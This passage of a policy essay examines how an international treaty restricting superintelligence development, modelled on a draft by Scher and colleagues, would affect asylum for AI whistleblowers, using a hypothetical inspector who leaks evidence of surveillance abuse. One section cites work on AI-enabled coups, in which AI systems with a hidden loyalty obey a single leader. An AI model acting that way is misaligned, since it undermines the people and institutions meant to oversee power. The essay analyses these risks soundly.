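People have already drafted treaties of this kind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more detailed draft. The institute is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

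Under the draft, nobody may use more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a system, about a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Anyone running more than 16 top-level chips together must do so in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which other states may later join. The council appoints the head of a technical body that coordinates monitoring, and each council member can veto that body's decisions.

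The draft is a limited treaty that leaves each state to punish forbidden research under its own laws. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, whose home states may supervise the interviews. The articles on research, inspection, disputes and enforcement do not require any state to surrender a suspect.

Its enforcement is nevertheless severe. The Council can call for sanctions against a state that breaks the agreement. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is about to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities as a last resort. The other members promise not to treat such measured action as a provocation. The draft directs this force at equipment and facilities, and forbids using it as a pretext for annexation or regime change.

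A limited treaty could become a surrender treaty with little redrafting. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Members of the International Criminal Court must arrest and hand over people it wants for such crimes. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court, but both have permanent seats on the UN Security Council. If the other three permanent members did not object, the Council could order a state to surrender an AI researcher, as it ordered Libya to hand over the Lockerbie suspects.

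### An inspector who runs

Tomas, a citizen of Tarn, inspects data centres in Orsa for the authority. He discovers that his superiors use its monitoring system to read the messages of journalists and judges who criticise them. He copies the records, gives them to a newspaper and flees to Velm. The authority accuses him of publishing secrets that would help someone build a forbidden system. The accusation is partly true, because the records also show which sites the inspectors never visit.

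Under a limited treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a fleeing whistleblower has a good chance of being admitted to another country. Their draft would have member states offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange a safe journey. This comes close to the guarantee that governments deleted from the Universal Declaration in 1948.

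But the clause protects only people who give credible information, in good faith, to a member state or to the treaty's organisation, and Tomas gave his to a newspaper. The information must also concern a breach of the agreement or something else that seriously risks human extinction. Reading a judge's messages does not risk human extinction, so Tomas would have to show that it broke the agreement's rules on confidentiality. He would have a better case if he had handed the records to Velm's government first.

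If the clause doesn't cover him, he can apply for refugee status. The hard part is showing that Tarn would persecute him or would not shield him from the authority. He must also link the danger to one of the Convention's five reasons. Courts in the United States and Canada have accepted that exposing corruption can count as a political opinion, but Scher and colleagues think the Convention may need an amendment or an extra agreement to cover AI whistleblowers.

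Velm's officials may then decide his case without taking orders from the authority. Whether Velm can withstand pressure depends on who applies it. If the records embarrass only China, the United States might gladly protect Tomas or support Velm. Scher and colleagues cite an American law of 1949 that let in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families, and another of 1992 that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. These laws gave people refuge with a rival of the government they had served. If the records embarrass both members of the Council, the two strongest countries have the same reason to want Tomas silenced. They could threaten Velm's trade and its supply of AI chips, and Velm may decide that protecting one inspector is not worth the risk.

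A surrender treaty removes Velm's choice. Tomas may still cross the border, because the train leaves before the warrant arrives. Once the warrant arrives, Velm must arrest him, and so must every other country he could reach. If every state has joined the treaty, he has nowhere to flee, whereas Shadrach Minkins could flee to Canada. Tomas can put his case to the authority's court, but that court is part of the organisation he has accused.

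Under a world government, the train to Velm takes him from one district to another. He is like the Roman fugitives Gibbon described, except that they could at least hope to reach Parthia. His only remaining protection is a province or court that has the final say on surrendering him and that the authority cannot replace.

| Condition | Limited treaty | Surrender treaty | World government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
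| Exit | Possible before an alert | Possible, but only to states that must arrest him | Impossible |
| Entry | Velm may admit him, and must if the whistleblower clause applies | Velm may admit him but must then arrest him | No foreign state exists |
| Independent host | Yes | No | Only a province or court with the final decision |
| Host able to resist | Doubtful if both leading powers want him | Less likely, since the law favours the authority | Very doubtful |
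| Lawful status | Velm can grant it | Little use once a warrant arrives | The authority can cancel it |

### How the authority's tools could defeat a willing host

Even under a limited treaty, Velm's right to protect Tomas is of little use if the authority can find him and take him, or stop him before he leaves.

Under the draft agreement, officials would mainly monitor chips, but they would also monitor people by tracking where former AI researchers work, placing auditors in risky organisations and sharing intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. An authority could watch a group of that size without watching everyone else, but it would have a reason to watch everyone if ordinary computers became powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues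 say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible, which is one of their reasons for restricting research now.

Bostrom describes a possible system of complete monitoring in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI systems. The systems pass suspicious scenes to human officers, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if it cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output. He imagines that humans and AI would also watch the officers for abuse. Tomas would need those watchers to be honest, because someone would see him copying the records before he could reach the train.

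Governments already use cameras and software to find wanted people. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of Glukhin online and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition, and ruled that they had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. Russia had left the European Convention by then, so the ruling could do little for him.

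Russia's police could not have used the Moscow cameras to follow Glukhin through Berlin. A worldwide authority might be able to follow Tomas anywhere if Velm's stations, banks and telephone companies used the authority's systems. Even if Velm's judges refused to surrender him, the authority could still track him through cameras in Velm's capital. To be an independent host, Velm would have to control its own cameras and records as well as its courts.

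AI could also replace officials who might have helped a fugitive. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers and civil servants. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one leader, or had been built with a hidden loyalty, people's refusal to cooperate would no longer do much to stop a coup. Fugitives have also depended on officials being free to refuse. Ho Feng Shan could issue thousands of visas in Vienna because he decided the applications himself, whereas an automated consulate would follow its instructions in every case.

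A third danger is military. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists AI surveillance and swarms of autonomous weapons among the tools that could help a government seize or keep total power. With a large enough lead, such a government could overpower any host, leaving every country as weak as Cyme was against Persia. Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower could, in theory, supply the control his argument calls for by imposing a scheme on everyone else. That would be the worst arrangement for refuge, because no other state could safely refuse the superpower's demands, even though the world would still have some 200 states.

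The survival of refuge therefore depends heavily on whether the authority has the technology or only forbids it. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would forbid superintelligence to the United States and China as well, so neither would gain a decisive weapon from running the Council. But Scher and colleagues also mention a single, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the ban. If that project succeeded and the authority controlled the result, other states would have no way to resist a demand to hand over Tomas.

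The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to think that abuse by such a power could last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments have been unstable partly because freer countries existed beside them. Leaders and citizens under totalitarian rule could see that people lived better elsewhere, and stronger rivals could defeat their governments. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of one arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these figures involve guesswork, and they are of little use for judging a treaty on AI because they concern a world state. But his fear of a permanent tyranny clearly depends heavily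 on the number of countries.

Supporters of an authority over AI can reply that refuge is also in danger without one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their agreement, since it centralises AI equipment and tracks researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they could gain more economic and military power than any state. Velm could not protect Ines from them either. This is a good argument for preventing anyone from gaining such power, but it does not show that the body doing this needs the power to collect fugitives.

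### Safeguards and who could enforce them

A treaty could limit the authority's power over people, but each limit needs someone who can enforce it when the authority breaks it.

Negotiators could start by keeping the list of offences short, perhaps covering only training above a fixed size and a few kinds of research. But AI changes quickly, so the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change the limits at once when waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft also assumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and beyond the limits is trying to build superintelligence. These rules make sense for deciding when to switch off a data centre, but they are much too loose for deciding whom to imprison. A host's court can correct this by asking whether the act was a crime under the host's own law when the suspect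 committed it, as the German judges asked in Puigdemont's case.

A rule against surrendering anyone for speech would be hard to apply, since research is dangerous largely because people can share it. The draft forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An authority over AI would want to prevent that kind of publication, and could describe Tomas's leak the same way. The treaty would do better to forbid surrender for publishing evidence of official misconduct, and let the host prosecute him if he also recklessly released technical details. For this to work, a judge in Velm must be able to read the records. The authority will probably say they are too secret to show her, as governments did when courts asked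 for the evidence behind the UN sanctions list.

National courts' right to refuse surrender is probably the most useful safeguard. The authority has no power over a Velmish judge's salary or career, and Velm's police obey her. The EU's judges had similar leverage over the UN sanctions list, and Velm's judges would keep theirs as long as the authority had no police of its own. A judge in Velm could prevent an open, lawful arrest of Tomas, though she could not stop the authority from imposing sanctions or sending agents to kidnap him.

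States could also insist on a right to leave, which Scher and colleagues include with twelve months' notice. A departing state would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are reasonable for a state that may want to build dangerous AI, but a year's notice is too long to help Tomas, who could be in a cell within a week. A separate right to leave only the surrender rules, with immediate effect, would suit his case much better. Velm could then refuse to hand him over while still accepting inspections and obeying the ban. Only Velm could enforce this right, and it would need allies if the authority's leading members objected.

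A promise of asylum for whistleblowers has a different weakness. The draft makes retaliation against them a violation, but the Executive Council decides whether a violation has occurred, and it can act only if the United States and China agree. Either country could therefore block a finding that it had mistreated a whistleblower. If Tomas had exposed the Council itself, his protection would depend on the people he had accused.

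The treaty could instead let the host decide who counts as a whistleblower. Several states outside the Council could promise places in advance for whistleblowers and their relatives, and agree who would take the next person, so that they did not wait for one another as governments did at Évian. If one host refused someone and another did too, the second would have to explain why. Even then, the arrangement would work only to the extent that the hosts could keep their promises under pressure.

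Distrust between the United States and China may be better protection than any of these clauses. The draft allows each country to use its own intelligence services to check compliance, and requires the technical body to give both countries everything it learns. Each would want to know what the other was hiding, so each would have a reason to shelter the other's informers. This protection would disappear if they found it convenient to exchange fugitives, as the Condor governments did.

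### Sheltering a person without permitting the work

Supporters of a strict authority can object that each of these safeguards leaves a gap, and that Bostrom warns against even a single gap. But Velm can protect a person without exempting its territory from the ban.

If Velm refuses to surrender Tomas, it can still lock away the technical parts of his records, let the authority's inspectors question him in Velm with a Velmish official present, and try him if he broke its law. If someone had actually trained a forbidden system, Velm could also seize the chips and bar him from working on AI. Article 1F might exclude such a person from refugee status because of his crimes, but Velm would still have to respect the ban on return to torture. Treaties against terrorism have long let a state prosecute a suspect instead of extraditing him. Bostrom's argument requires control over dangerous work in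 every territory, but it does not by itself require one body to hold every suspect.

The security objection remains serious, because a researcher takes his knowledge with him. He could teach others in secret, and if only a few hundred people know how to do the most advanced work, even one of them matters. A host could also use asylum as a cover for recruitment. After the Second World War, the United States brought in German rocket engineers to work on its weapons, and an ambitious government could do the same with AI researchers while calling them refugees. A trial at home can also be a sham, which is why Britain and the United States would not let Libya try the Lockerbie suspects.

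Public fear could make these objections hard to resist. Bostrom thinks that if easily made bombs had already destroyed a few great cities, people would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A government that sheltered a suspect would then look reckless, even if the suspect was innocent.

But leaving people nowhere to flee also makes them less safe, because the authority or its leading members might secretly break the ban. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people know about a hidden project. If each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it when there is somewhere safe to go, and they decide independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of any report falls to 18 per cent. Scher and colleagues include asylum in their draft for the same reason. They note that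 the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons does not protect informants whose own governments retaliate. They worry mainly about states cheating, but inspectors can cheat too, and people like Tomas are among the few who would find out.

The risk Velm takes by sheltering someone depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. As long as it requires thousands of chips, a researcher in Velm can do little without a large data centre, which inspectors could find. If a home computer were enough, the authority would have a much better reason to pursue everyone who knew how to use one for this purpose. Tomas knows which sites the inspectors never visit, but that knowledge would be useless if the authority started inspecting them.
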